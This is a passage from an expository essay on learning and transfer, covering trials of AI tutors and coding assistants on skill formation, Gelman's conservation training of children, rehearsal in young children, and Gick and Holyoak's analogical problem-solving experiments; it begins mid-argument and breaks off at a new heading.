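Present-day models make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics than GPT-4 did in 2023, but the researchers' estimates suggest that more accurate answers would mostly have raised practice scores. On problems that GPT-4 never got wrong, the plain chatbot raised practice scores by about 36 points, roughly as much as the tutor did. It still produced no gain on the matching exam problems, and the estimated loss of 3.5 points could be due to chance.

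Pupils misjudged how the help had affected them. Those with the plain chatbot did not think they had done worse on the exam or learned less, and those with the tutor overestimated how well they had done.

### Programmers learning a new library

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a similar trial with 52 programmers, most of them professionals or freelancers. None had used Trio, a library (a collection of ready-made code) for programs that do several things at once, such as continuing other work while waiting for data. They had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, one of which was to write a timer that prints a message every second while other parts of the program run.

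Half of the participants had an AI assistant that could write the complete solution if asked. The other half had the same instructions and could search the web. Soon after finishing the tasks, everyone took a quiz without AI.

The AI group was not significantly faster, although all of its members finished both tasks and four of the 26 people in the other group did not. It did clearly worse on the quiz. Shen and Tamkin put the gap at 4.15 points out of 27, about 15% of the total, though they describe it as 17%. Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, reports averages of 50% for the AI group and 67% for the other group.

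The quiz covered the same seven concepts as the tasks but did not repeat the tasks. The programmers had been writing code, while the quiz asked them to explain concepts, say what a piece of code does, and find the errors in it. The groups' scores differed most on finding errors. A typical programmer without AI had run into three errors while working, and a typical programmer with AI had run into one. The questions about errors were therefore closer to what the group without AI had practised, and Thorndike and Woodworth's theory of identical elements would predict that this group would do better on them. A quiz on giving an AI assistant good instructions might have favoured the AI group.

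Scores differed widely depending on how people used the assistant. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the AI group into six patterns of use. Twelve people had the assistant write all or much of the code, or fix their errors, and the average scores for their patterns ranged from 24% to 39%. Twelve others asked it to explain things, and some also had it write code. The averages for their patterns ranged from 65% to 86%, though the 86% comes from only two people.

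These people chose how to use the assistant, and those who asked about concepts may have been more curious or more skilled to begin with, so their scores don't show that asking for explanations protects learning. Together, the twelve averaged about 69%, roughly the same as the people who had no AI, which suggests that the assistant's explanations at best did no harm.

The trial also shows how hard it can be to take help away. In the first pilot study, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. Stricter instructions in the second pilot reduced this only to about 25%, so Shen and Tamkin moved to a different recruitment platform and checked the screen recordings. In a third pilot, people scrolled through the quiz and worked out answers from code in other questions, so the researchers split it across several pages.

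### Failing without help for other reasons

People can also fail without help because they stop trying. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) describes three experiments by Liu and colleagues in which AI improved people's performance in mathematics and reading. On later tasks without AI, they did worse and gave up sooner than people who had never had it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) puts the loss at about 0.42 standard deviations, enough to move an average person down to about the 34th percentile. The loss was concentrated among people who had asked for solutions rather than hints. Someone who quits after two minutes may be able to solve the problem in five, so a low score here partly reflects a lack of persistence.

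Long use of a tool may also weaken a skill a person already had. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cites a study of several hospitals that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths called adenomas during colonoscopies. In examinations done without the AI, doctors found adenomas 28.4% of the time before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The doctors did better before the AI arrived, so it was not the original source of their ability. The study had no randomised comparison group, though, and other things may have changed at the hospitals in the meantime.

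### Trials with no harm, and trials with a gain

Students who lose the gain from AI help don't always end up behind those who never had it. In a trial at the Technical University of Munich, which the 2026 survey describes, 452 beginners in programming worked on a 90-minute Java exercise with ChatGPT, with a tutor called Iris that guided them towards a solution, or without AI. Both AI groups did better on the exercise. On a supervised knowledge test without AI, all three groups scored about the same. After adjusting for what students knew at the start, the Iris group was 0.07 standard deviations behind the group that had no AI, and the ChatGPT group was 0.01 behind.

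In Munich, too, the students' extra success came from the help, but ChatGPT did them no measurable harm, unlike the plain chatbot in Turkey. The two trials differ in the students' age, the subject and the test, so it's hard to say which difference explains the results.

Other trials have found that AI improves learning. In *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*, Kestin, Miller and colleagues (2025) compared an AI tutor with physics classes at Harvard. The 194 students took two lessons, one week apart, on surface tension and fluid flow. Each student had one lesson with the tutor and the other in class, and took a test of prior knowledge before each. The students gained more from the lessons with the tutor.

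This is a demanding test because the comparison group had good teaching. According to the public broadcaster KQED, students in the class worked on problems together while the lecturer gave feedback, and the tutor used the same activities and feedback notes. The tutor encouraged students to try a problem before it revealed the answer. The researchers measured the gains immediately after the lesson and on the same topic, so the result supports near transfer at most.

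The Turkish tutor also had teachers' notes and withheld answers, but its pupils did no better than the book group. One possible reason is that a tutor has more to add when nobody has explained the subject yet. The Turkish pupils were revising topics they had already covered, and a teacher had reviewed them just beforehand. The Harvard students were learning the material for the first time, and Harvard (2024) reports that the researchers recommend using the tutor to introduce new material.

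In *StudentBench* (2026), students preparing for the GRE, the American graduate admissions exam, took a test, spent an hour with an AI or a human tutor, and then took a second test with different questions. The gains were equivalent, meaning any difference was probably less than a quarter of a standard deviation. The researchers never let the AI tutors see the second test and told them not to speculate about what was on it, so the tutors could not coach students on the answers. Without a group that only practised, like Stevenson's, the study can't show how much students learned from either kind of tutoring.

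*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports a larger trial, in which instructors designed AI tools for their own courses, with 7,200 students over three semesters. Students learned more, as measured by ordinary university exams taken in person under supervision. These exams are much closer to what universities care about than a quiz at the end of an hour. Because the instructors chose different tools, the result supports letting teachers design them more than it supports any one design.

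### What a lasting gain leaves open

These gains need not have come from AI help during the test, because the AI was gone or the tutor had no access to the questions. It is still unclear whether the help built the ability or revealed it, even with a good comparison group.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* summarises a trial by Contractor and Reyes (2026) in which access to an AI assistant raised the unaided scores of 211 people by 0.27 standard deviations, enough to move an average person to about the 61st percentile. Most of the gain remained after a week. The gain was concentrated among people who had used the assistant to explain concepts. Those who had used it to write text did not keep their gains once the assistant was taken away.

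Randomisation makes the groups alike before the help, so it can show that the assistant's explanations caused the gain, but not whether they taught people something new or reminded them of what they already knew. Suppose that each group has 100 people, and that 40 in each learned the relevant method years ago but no longer think of using it. The explanations remind the 40 in the AI group, who pass the test, while the 40 in the other group fail. The AI group is then 40 passes ahead, though nobody has learned anything new.

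The week's delay doesn't show whether the help revealed an ability or built it, either. It does show that people weren't just repeating an answer they had read minutes earlier, but someone reminded of an old method could easily remember it for a week, as could someone who had learned a new one.

A test given before the help can miss things participants already know, as Ferrara's could have. It is safer to choose material that no participant could have seen before. Shen and Tamkin came close by recruiting only programmers who had never used Trio, but 38 of their 52 participants had used asyncio, an older Python library for the same kind of programming. Those 38 may already have known some of what they showed on the quiz.

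## Teaching children conservation: one transfer result, two explanations

Psychologists who study young children can't look for learners who are new to the material, as Shen and Tamkin did with programmers. By five, a child has seen people pour drinks, spread out toys and squash dough hundreds of times. When a short lesson improves her answers about such things, psychologists can't easily tell how much she already knew.

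Researchers have argued about this most in studies of conservation, the knowledge that an amount stays the same when only its shape or arrangement changes. An experimenter shows a child two identical glasses of water, and the child agrees that they hold the same amount. The experimenter then pours one into a taller, narrower glass and asks again. Most children under about six say the tall glass has more. Similarly, if the experimenter spreads out one of two matching rows of counters, they say the longer row has more.

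The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget, who devised these tests, thought the mistakes came from the way young children reason in general. In his account, a child below about seven judges by one feature, such as the height of the water, and cannot mentally undo the pouring. Older children can, because they have acquired a connected set of mental operations that they can reverse. They apply these operations to some quantities earlier than others. Gelman and Baillargeon (1983) report in *A Review of Some Piagetian Concepts* that Piaget dated conservation of number to age six or seven, mass to eight and weight to ten.

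Piaget doubted that a teacher could teach this ability directly. He thought that children take in new information through mental structures they already have, and that they learn nothing lasting without a relevant one. *Learning Development and Education* gives the example of a child who learns from a particular problem that an object's weight stays constant, but doesn't understand why and so can't apply the law to other objects. Piaget called this learning in the specific sense. He thought that only development, a much slower and wider process, gave children an understanding they could generalise.

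On this view, if a lesson teaches only specific answers, children who have had it should do well on the practised problems and poorly on others.

### Gelman's experiment

In 1969 the psychologist Rochel Gelman published an experiment that seemed to contradict the prediction. She suspected that five-year-olds fail conservation tests because they attend to the wrong features, such as the length of a row, instead of quantity. She tested kindergarteners on the conservation of number, length, liquid and clay, and chose children who failed.

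The main training consisted of 192 trials in 32 sets of six, with half of the sets about number and half about length. On each trial the child saw three rows of chips or three sticks, and had to point to two that had the same number or length, or to two that differed. The experimenter then told her whether she was right. The table shows an invented number problem that follows Gelman's plan, in which the child has to find the two rows with the same number of chips.

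| Trial | Chips on the table | Answer of a child who judges by length |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Two rows of five with their ends level, and a shorter row of three | Right |
| 2 to 5 | The same chips, but with one row of five spread out and the row of three stretched to match the other five | Wrong |
| 6 | The same chips, arranged so that length neither helps nor misleads | None, because she has to go by number |

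The length problems followed the same plan, with two six-inch sticks and one ten-inch stick, for example. Platner (1976), in *The Conservation of Number*, explains that Gelman alternated the two kinds of problem so that the child had to work out each time whether to attend to length or to another feature. The colours, sizes, shapes and starting arrangements also changed from set to set.

The trained group and the two comparison groups each had 20 children. One comparison group worked through the same chips and sticks without being told whether their answers were right. The other was told, but only practised picking out from sets of objects those that were the same or different. If practice with the words "same" and "different" had been enough, this group would have improved too.

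Gelman tested everyone the day after training and again two to three weeks later. The trained children got nearly all the length and number questions right. They also got most of the liquid and clay questions right, although the training had included neither, and they could justify their answers. The gains lasted to the later test. Children who had seen the same displays without feedback improved a little on length and number and hardly at all on liquid and clay.

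### What the untrained questions can prove

The training had ended at least a day earlier, so the experimenter was no longer supplying part of the answer. The two remaining explanations are that the training revealed an ability or that it built one. Gelman argued that it revealed one.

1. Before the training, the children failed the tests on number, length, liquid and clay.
2. The training used only chips and sticks.
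3. Afterwards, the children got most of the liquid and clay questions right.
4. Training on chips and sticks cannot teach a child about liquid and clay.
5. Therefore the children already understood that liquid and clay keep their amount, and the training directed their attention to it.

The first three statements report what happened. The fourth is a doubtful assumption, because a lesson on chips can teach a principle that also holds for water. Perhaps the children learned that moving things about doesn't change how much there is, and then applied this rule to pouring and squashing. The children in Judd's experiment did something similar when they used an explanation of refraction to hit a target at a new depth. According to Platner's summary of Gelman's conclusions, the training seemed to bring the children to a general rule, such as "it doesn't matter what you do".

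Learning to count the chips and ignore the length of the row would not explain the transfer to liquid, because children can't count water. Gelman and Baillargeon describe a study in which Robert Siegler showed adults only the final displays from conservation problems and asked whether the amounts were equal. The adults were always right about number, and often counted, but they were right on only 60% of the clay problems and 61% of the liquid ones. An adult who watches the pouring knows the answer because nobody has added or removed any water. A child who conserves liquid after Gelman's training must be reasoning in the same way, either from a rule she has just learned or from an understanding she already had.

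The lower scores on liquid and clay don't favour either explanation. A child who has just learned a rule with chips may not see that it applies to pouring, and a child who already understands that pouring doesn't change the amount of water may still be distracted by its height. The averages could also combine two different groups of children. If 12 of the 20 trained children answered every liquid and clay question correctly and the other eight answered none correctly, the average would be 60%, and the training might have revealed an ability in the 12 and done nothing for the rest.

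By 1983 Gelman had a different argument for prior ability. She and Baillargeon accepted Piaget's premise that training works only on a child who already has some relevant mental structure, but they used it to argue against his conclusion. If preschool children benefit from training, they must already have at least part of the structure. Gelman also reinterpreted her own experiment. The feedback may have made children notice a conflict between how long a row looked and how many chips it held, but only a child who already had some idea of quantity could have noticed it.

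This is a good reason to think the children started with something, but a much weaker reason to think they already understood the conservation of liquid, because a child can have an idea of quantity without knowing that pouring preserves it. Anyone who accepts the premise has also ruled out in advance that training could build such an ability from nothing, so every successful lesson counts as evidence of prior ability, whatever its length or content.

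### Piaget's three questions

Piaget did not deny that training could change children's answers. In a 1964 paper on development and learning, he set out three questions that he wanted answered before he would accept that it had changed anything more:

- Does the learning last?
- How far does it generalise?
- What was the child's level before the training, and what has the training added to it?

Gelman's results show that the learning lasts at least two or three weeks, long enough to rule out a child repeating what she heard the day before. In *Role of measurement operations in the acquisition of conservation*, Bearison worked with 17 kindergarteners who failed to conserve. He had them measure liquid in separate units, then count and compare the units. They went on to conserve area, mass, number and length as well as liquid, and the effects lasted seven months. Over seven months, though, some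 children will begin to conserve without any training, so a researcher needs to retest untrained children too.

Bearison's explanation was that the children had started approaching the problems by quantity instead of appearance. That does not settle whether he revealed an ability or built one, because a child can use a new habit of thinking about quantity to draw on things she has known for years.

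Gelman's children generalised their learning further than Piaget would have expected. They also gave reasons for their answers, which can help distinguish understanding from a learned response. Platner describes a study in which Samuel Roll trained Colombian kindergarteners with dolls and beds. He spread the dolls out, had the children predict whether they would still fit their beds, and then put the dolls back. Afterwards, 11 of the 16 trained children answered number questions about new objects correctly, compared with 4 of 28 untrained children. When Roll counted only children who could also justify their answers, the figures fell to 4 of 16 and 3 of 28. Most of the trained children who answered correctly had either learned what to say or had an understanding they couldn't put into words.

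The weakest part of Gelman's experiment is its measure of what children understood before training. Her pretests sorted children only into those who conserved and those who did not, so a child about to grasp conservation and one who was years away would both have failed.

### The Geneva training studies and Kuhn's objection

Piaget's colleagues Bärbel Inhelder, Hermine Sinclair and Magali Bovet focused on children's starting levels in their training experiments, published in 1974 as *Learning and the Development of Cognition*. They set up situations in which a child's expectations would conflict with one another or with what she saw. In one, water ran from two identical jars through jars of different widths into another identical pair. A child who thought the narrow jar had gained water then had to explain why the final levels were equal. The researchers followed each child's progress separately.

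Children who already showed partial understanding gained more than children who showed none. Inhelder and Sinclair reported in 1969 that the lower a child's starting level, the more her gains tended to be limited to the problem or field she had practised. They also concluded that a child must conserve number before she can succeed even partly in such training. Some children in the 1974 studies reasoned well about separate objects but had great difficulty applying the same reasoning to materials such as liquid.

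The Geneva results are hard to reconcile with Gelman's. Her children failed the number tests, yet after training most of their answers about liquid and clay were correct. One possibility is that her pretests missed children who partly understood number, and the training revealed or completed that partial understanding. The other is that the Geneva training was a poor way to teach, since watching water run through jars is a much less direct lesson than 192 questions with the right answer given after each one. In that case, children at a low level might be able to learn far more than the Geneva group believed.

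The American psychologist Deanna Kuhn raised a broader objection in a 1974 article, *Inducing Development Experimentally*. She questioned whether training produced the same changes that children go through on their own. Even if it did, an experiment shows only that a certain experience can lead to conservation, and children who aren't trained may acquire it in another way.

The variety of successful methods supports Kuhn's objection. Children have learned to conserve through feedback, by putting dolls back into beds, by counting and by watching other children. Gelman and Baillargeon cite a review by Harry Beilin, which found that training based on conflict worked only sometimes and that training without conflict could also work. Children outside the laboratory cannot all be learning by all of these methods. Kuhn's objection also limits Gelman's conclusion, because if the training revealed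 an existing understanding of liquid, the experiment doesn't explain where that understanding came from.

### Which observations would separate the two explanations

Finer pretests could help decide between the two explanations. Siegler gave children aged three to nine 24 problems each on number, liquid and clay. In some problems the experimenter only rearranged the material, and in others he added or removed some. Siegler could infer each child's rule from the pattern of her answers, whereas a standard test would record only a pass or a failure. On number, many four- to six-year-olds used a mixed rule. They knew that a row had more if someone had added a counter to it, but went by length when nothing had been added or removed. So a child can fail the standard number test and still know a good deal about what changes a quantity.

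Siegler found no such halfway stage for liquid and clay. Children either judged by the most obvious feature, such as height, or reasoned correctly from what the experimenter had done. Many still judged by appearance at nine. This is awkward for the view that Gelman's five-year-olds already understood liquid, because the ability would then have to go unused for years in children without special training. The standard questions might be misleading enough to cause this, but anyone who relies on that explanation should give evidence for it.

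Irvin Schonfeld's tests suggest that a test like Siegler's can miss some partial knowledge. In *The Child's Understanding of Correspondence Relations* (1990), Schonfeld found that children who failed a number conservation test still did better than chance on some other comparisons of quantity. In *The child's understanding of functional relations in the domain of liquid quantity* (1994), Schonfeld gave four- to seven-year-olds problems in which two differences between amounts of liquid pointed the same way or in opposite directions. Among the children who did not yet conserve, the more advanced had some success when both differences pointed the same way.

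A researcher could give tests like these before repeating Gelman's training. If only the children with partial knowledge of liquid conservation improved on the liquid tasks, the training probably drew on that knowledge. If children who showed none improved just as much, the case for a newly learned rule would be stronger.

The amount of training matters too. In a 1978 study by Gold, which Gelman and Baillargeon describe, children of about five and a half had only eight trials before the conservation test. In these trials, they counted the objects in each of two rows and said whether the rows had the same number. Of the 29 children, 22 passed one standard number test and 20 passed another. Six weeks later, 19 of them also conserved liquid, and after fourteen weeks the scores were slightly higher. None of the 19 children in the control group, who had seen the same displays without counting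 first, conserved on any test at any time. Gold argued that such brief experience was unlikely to have taught conservation, and that the children had come to understand what the experimenter was asking.

Other results support the same conclusion. James McGarrigle and Margaret Donaldson found that four- to six-year-olds were more likely to conserve when a "naughty" teddy bear disturbed the objects, apparently by accident. The researchers changed only the test and gave no lesson. In a study by Botvin and Murray, children who failed to conserve improved after just watching an experimenter test other children, and the improvement spread from weight and mass to number and length. The newly successful children didn't copy the reasons they had heard. They tended to say that nobody had added or taken away anything, while the children who could already conserve tended to say that the change could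 be reversed or that one dimension made up for another.

Gelman's comparison group is evidence for the other explanation. These children saw 192 trials with changing displays but got no feedback, and they barely improved. If they had only needed to attend to quantity, the trials might have been enough. Feedback can direct attention, but it also gives the child the right answers, from which she can work out a rule. Gelman's design could separate these effects better if different groups of children received 2, 8, 16 or 32 sets of problems. A jump in liquid scores after a few sets would suggest that the children had grasped what the question meant, while a slow rise as the problems became more varied would look more like learning a rule.

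Quick learners would complicate this, because a bright child might work out a new rule from two sets. Researchers therefore also need to train children who start at different levels and compare those who learn the practised problems equally fast. Curcio, Robbins and Ela faced this difficulty when they taught number conservation with rings on children's fingers, in a study that Platner summarises. The finger group did better than children who had other training, but they had started ahead because they already knew that spreading their fingers didn't change how many they had. So the researchers gave the other training to 16 new children who had passed the same pretests. Immediately afterwards, 11 of the 16 children in the finger group conserved, compared with 7 of the 16 new children. That difference could easily be due to chance, but the difference at the delayed test was statistically significant.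 The researchers concluded that both the kind of training and the child's starting point mattered.

The most useful questions would be those that the suspected rule gets wrong. The rule, that moving things around doesn't change how much there is, gives the right answer for both liquid and clay, so neither can serve as the test. Suppose instead that an experimenter lays a loop of string on a table as a circle and then pulls it into a long, thin shape. The string is as long as before, but the space inside is much smaller. A child who has learned the rule should say that the space is the same, and so should a child who has merely learned to answer "the same" whenever the experimenter asks. If trained children made this mistake more often than untrained ones, the training must have given them something new, even if they had already understood conservation of liquid.

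## Rehearsal and the radiation problem: skills that are present but not used

The children in Gelman's experiment succeeded on new problems, and psychologists disagreed about why. Failure on new problems is just as hard to interpret, because a learner may lack the ability or may have it and not use it. Psychologists have studied this difference in young children trying to remember pictures and in university students asked to work out how to cure a hypothetical patient.

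### Children who could rehearse but did not

Adults who have to remember a phone number for a few seconds usually repeat it to themselves, which psychologists call rehearsal. In 1966 John Flavell, David Beach and Jack Chinsky tested whether young children do the same. An experimenter laid out some pictures and pointed to several of them in turn. The child waited 15 seconds in a toy space helmet with the visor down, then pointed to the same pictures in the same order. An assistant who could lip-read watched the child's mouth, and saw signs of rehearsal in 2 of 20 kindergarteners, 12 of 20 second-graders and 17 of 20 fifth-graders.

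The thesis *Inducing subvocalization in preschool children* sets out two explanations for why the youngest children did not rehearse. Under the mediational-deficiency hypothesis, a young child can say the right words at the right time but benefits less from them than an older child would. Under the production-deficiency hypothesis, the child does not produce the words at the right time unless prompted. A child with a production deficiency should therefore remember more as soon as an adult tells her to rehearse, while a child with a mediational deficiency should not.

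In *Spontaneous and Induced Verbal Rehearsal in a Recall Task*, Keeney, Cannizzo and Flavell (1967) studied first-graders, because at six or seven some children rehearse and others don't. The children who rehearsed remembered more. The researchers then told those who had not rehearsed to whisper the names of the pictures until it was time to point, and their recall rose to about the level of the others. When the researchers later let these children choose whether to whisper, more than half stopped.

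The table shows how the possibilities would look in a test with five pictures. The scores are invented.

| Child | Left alone | Told to rehearse | Free to choose again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rehearses already | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Production deficiency, cured by being told once | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Production deficiency, not cured | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Mediation deficiency | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Most of the first-graders who had not rehearsed fit the third row. The experimenter supplied only the decision to rehearse, and the children did all the remembering. They already knew the names of the pictures and could whisper, and a few words from an adult are too short a lesson to have built much. Because the gain depended on the instruction, the last column alone makes it seem that the help supplied the success.

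"Ability" has two parts in this case. The children had the skill of rehearsing, which the instruction revealed, but they did not reliably choose to use it. Finding out whether a child's memory can make use of rehearsal requires a test with the instruction, which measures only the skill. A teacher who wants to know how the child will get on next week needs a test without the instruction, because it also measures whether the child chooses to rehearse.

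The preschool thesis extends the finding to younger children. When the experimenter encouraged them to rehearse, they did so both while looking at the pictures and in a rehearsal period afterwards, and rehearsing in that later period improved their recall. This counts against a complete mediation deficiency even before school age, but a partial one is still possible, since a preschooler might gain less from each repetition than a ten-year-old.

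A child may stop rehearsing, even though it works, because she has not noticed that it helped. Rehearsing also takes effort, and a child who gets three pictures right may be satisfied with three. If so, telling her to rehearse again will not help for long, and it would be better to teach her to check whether she is ready for the test.

In *Training Self-Checking Routines for Estimating Test Readiness*, Brown, Campione and Barclay (1979) worked with pupils who had mild intellectual disabilities and mental ages of about six or about eight. Each child was given more pictures than she could remember at a glance. She studied them for as long as she liked and rang a bell when she felt ready to recall them. Some children learned ways of studying that included a check, such as trying to name the next picture before looking at it. A comparison group only named the pictures.

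The children with a mental age of about eight who had learned to check themselves were still doing better a year later. The researchers then gave them a different task, studying short stories until they could retell the main points. The trained children studied longer than the untrained children and remembered more. The younger group improved while the researchers were prompting them but did not keep the gains.

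The children succeeded with stories, a different kind of material, a year later and without help. Much of the gain may have come from studying longer. That doesn't undermine the result, since the check was meant to keep a child studying until she was ready, but it makes it hard to say whether the lesson gave the children a better way of studying or only persuaded them that studying longer was worth the trouble. Children of this mental age could probably already test themselves if someone told them to. Most of them seem to have gained the habit of doing so, which a lesson can build from skills they already had.

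### The fortress and the tumour

Adults also leave useful knowledge unused. The best-known demonstration uses a puzzle devised by the psychologist Karl Duncker. A patient has an inoperable stomach tumour. Rays strong enough to destroy the tumour would also destroy the healthy tissue they pass through, and weaker rays would harm neither. How can a doctor destroy the tumour and spare the tissue?

The solution that interests psychologists is to aim many weak rays at the tumour from different directions at once. Each ray is harmless to the tissue it passes through, but together they are strong enough to destroy the tumour where they meet. Few people think of this. Only two of Duncker's 42 participants did, both with prompting from him.

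In *Analogical Problem Solving*, Gick and Holyoak (1980) gave people a story to read before the radiation problem. A general wants to capture a fortress in the middle of a country. Many roads lead to it, but mines on the roads will explode if a large force passes. He splits his army into small groups, which take different roads and arrive together. The army corresponds to the rays, the fortress to the tumour, and the villages near the mines to the healthy tissue.

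Gick and Holyoak varied whether people had the story and whether anyone told them to use it. Some people could reread the story while they worked. Others had first memorised it for what they thought was a memory test, either as the only story or between two stories unrelated to the tumour.

| What people had | Told that a story might help? | People | Found the many-rays answer |
|---|---|---|---|
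| No story | No | 50 | 8% |
| The fortress story, open to rereading | Yes | 47 | 76% |
| Three memorised stories, one about the fortress | Yes | 12 | 92% |
| Three memorised stories, one about the fortress | No | 15 | 20% |
| The fortress story, memorised just before the problem | No | 17 | 41% |

The people given three stories got a one-sentence hint that one of the stories might help, without being told which one or how. With the hint, 92% answered correctly, compared with 20% without it. Even 20% may be too high, because two of the three people who succeeded without the hint gave incomplete answers and said they had not thought of using the stories.

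People who got no hint remembered the fortress story about as well as those who did. Gick and Holyoak divided the story into 43 short statements and counted how many each person had written down in the memory test. The average was 32 for those who later received the hint and 33.5 for those who did not. Twelve of the 15 people without the hint said afterwards that they had not thought of using the stories.

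In another experiment, Gick and Holyoak had 37 people memorise the fortress story, 17 before seeing the tumour problem and 20 after a first attempt at it. Sixteen solved the problem without a hint, two of them before they had read the story. The experimenters then told the other 21 to try using the story, and 12 of them succeeded. An examiner who stopped before the hint would have been wrong to conclude that these 12 could not apply the story.

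Extra time alone does not explain the 12 successes. Ten other people went through the same steps with an irrelevant story about identical twins. One solved the problem before reading the story, and none of the other nine solved it afterwards, even when the experimenters told them to use the story.

### What the hint did and what the story did

People in these experiments received two kinds of help, a story and a hint. The story gave them an idea that hardly anyone has without it. The hint didn't mention armies or rays, so it could only bring out what they had taken from the story. The story therefore built the ability to solve the tumour problem, or at least supplied its main idea, and the hint revealed it. When a language model fails a test and then passes it with a better prompt, we can likewise ask whether the prompt built the ability or revealed it.

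However, people did learn a little from the hint, namely that the problem had a solution and roughly where to look for it. Some people who had been given no story asked the experimenter whether there really was a solution. Someone who knows that one of three stories contains the key has much less to search through than someone who thinks the medical puzzle is unconnected to anything else.

Readers still had to work out how the parts of the story corresponded to the parts of the problem, so the story did not simply give them the answer. Gick and Holyoak tested this with a version in which the general wants to hold a parade that the whole country can see. He again splits his army and sends it down many roads at once, described in almost the same words, but his reason no longer resembles the doctor's. When invited to use the story, 49% of people given this version found the many-rays answer,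 against 76% of those given the attack version. If people had been copying the general's action, the two versions should have worked about equally well.

Even people who thought of the idea themselves did not always use it. In another experiment, 45 people read about the general's problem without its solution and suggested what he might do. They then worked on the tumour problem, with instructions to use the earlier one if they could. Of the 22 who had suggested sending small groups down different roads, nine (41%) found the many-rays answer, compared with three (13%) of the 23 who had not.

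The comparison between 41% and 13% was not randomised, so some of the gap may be due to better problem-solvers doing well on both problems. Thirteen people had the general's solution and still failed. Gick and Holyoak note that most people had suggested about three things the general might do, so the useful idea was one of several. Some versions also left out that the groups must arrive together. A person can therefore have the idea, know that the earlier problem may help, and still fail because her version lacks a detail that matters more to the doctor than to the general.

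Reading the story also kept people from offering some of their other ideas. In the experiment with 76% success, people who read the fortress story made 1.17 other suggestions on average, while people without a story made 2.12. Of the people without a story, 28% suggested some way to protect the healthy tissue or make it less sensitive to the rays, compared with 2% of those who read the story. Both groups were introductory psychology students, so they were presumably about equally capable of thinking of this. An examiner looking for that idea would have found it less often in people who had received help.

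### When people notice a connection for themselves

A hidden resemblance may not fully explain why people fail to use the fortress story, because even clues that give the answer away can go unused. In Perfetto, Bransford and Franks (1983), people first rated whether various statements were true, then tried to solve riddles whose answers were in those statements. In one riddle, a man has married twenty women in the same town. All of them are alive, he has divorced none of them, and he has broken no law. The matching statement says that a minister marries several people each week. According to Needham and Begg (1991), in *Problem-oriented training promotes spontaneous analogical transfer*, only people who knew that the statements were relevant solved more riddles than people who had not seen the statements.

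These participants clearly had the ability to see that a minister can marry twenty women, because they had read the answer minutes earlier and could use it as soon as someone told them to. Perfetto and colleagues' result is therefore a much purer case of unused knowledge than the fortress story, where a person must also work out how the story maps onto the radiation problem.

Later experiments found conditions under which people use such clues unprompted, but the effect was easily lost. Needham and Begg report that when Bowden gave people two minutes per riddle instead of 40 seconds, those without a hint did as well as those with one. When Ross, Ryan and Tenpenny changed the order of the riddles, the benefit disappeared. Stein and colleagues found that wording mattered. One of their riddles was about a home that became smaller because the sun came out. People solved it more often after reading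 that an igloo is a home the sun can damage than after reading that heat can damage an igloo.

*Schema Induction and Analogical Transfer* (Gick and Holyoak, 1983) tested ways to help people draw the general principle out of a single story, such as the one about the fortress. People summarised the story, were told the principle or were shown a diagram. None of this did much to make them use the story without a hint. Reading two stories with the same principle worked better. Gick and Holyoak suggested that comparing the two leads a person to form a schema, a general pattern without the armies or the roads, which is easier to recognise in a new problem. Gentner, Loewenstein and colleagues (2009) describe comparing examples during learning as the best-established way to get people to apply a shared pattern elsewhere.

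Comparing stories has a limited effect, though. Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) extended the work to three stories, and Needham and Begg point out that in one experiment only about half of the participants solved the tumour problem, even after questions that made them compare all three. The participants had also spent about an hour on these materials, so some may have guessed that the last problem would be like the others. Spencer and Weisberg tested whether the laboratory setting was acting as a hint. They had a new experimenter hand out the tumour problem, printed in a different ink and typeface from the two stories, and people no longer solved it without being told of the connection.

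Needham and Begg got much higher rates by changing what people did with the stories. Sixty students read five stories, each with a difficulty and its solution. The researchers told half the students to memorise the stories and the other half to try to explain why each solution was correct. After each story, the experimenter explained the solution to both groups on a blackboard. All the students then tried five new problems, each with the same underlying solution as one of the stories. Without a story, no more than 10% of people could solve any given problem.

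Students who had memorised the stories solved 69% of the problems, and students who had tried to explain them solved 90%. Nobody told either group that the stories would help. The students' explanations almost always missed the principle, and both groups then heard the correct explanation, so the difference does not come from what the students wrote. Needham and Begg think that trying to explain a story takes the same kind of thinking as solving a new problem, so people who do it are more likely to be reminded of the story. In another of their experiments, which tested recall, students who had memorised the stories remembered them better.

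These rates are high enough to raise Spencer and Weisberg's question. Five stories followed by five puzzles in one sitting, all from the same experimenter, may strongly suggest to students that the two are connected. The students do not seem to have worked this out gradually during the test, because the memorising group solved the first problem about as often as the later ones (21 of 30, against 18 to 22). But they could have guessed the connection before the first problem, and the blackboard explanations may have encouraged them to.

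### Is transfer with a hint really transfer?

In *The Case for the Prosecution*, the opening chapter of *Transfer on Trial*, Douglas Detterman (1993) argued that transfer is rare, and that many of the studies known for demonstrating it depend on some trick, such as telling people that the earlier material will help. In his view, someone who uses a story because an experimenter told her to is following an instruction. He advised teachers to teach people directly what they need to know, and not to count on their working it out from something else.

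The rate of spontaneous transfer in Gick and Holyoak's experiment with three stories was 20% or less, and Detterman is right that 92% is the wrong figure to quote for it. Spencer and Weisberg also support his argument, since real life changes much more than the ink. People who face a difficult decision at work don't usually have someone to tell them which of the books they read last year is relevant.

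But an instruction to use a story cannot produce the answer by itself, as the people with the story about twins show. The 12 people who had failed succeeded after the experimenters' instruction because they had understood the fortress story and could adapt it, so they did much more than follow an instruction. Spontaneous transfer is also not always as rare as Detterman suggested. Of the 37 people who memorised only the fortress story, 14 (38%) found the answer after reading it and before any hint, compared with about 10% of people without the story.

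The disagreement is partly over what "transfer" should mean. If it means using what one knows in a new situation without help, a hint invalidates the test. If it means having knowledge in a form that could be used in a new situation, a hint is a reasonable part of the test, and leaving it out makes people look less capable than they are. Gick and Holyoak measured both in the same people by asking first without a hint and then with one. A production deficiency accounts for the difference between the two results.

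### Preparation for future learning

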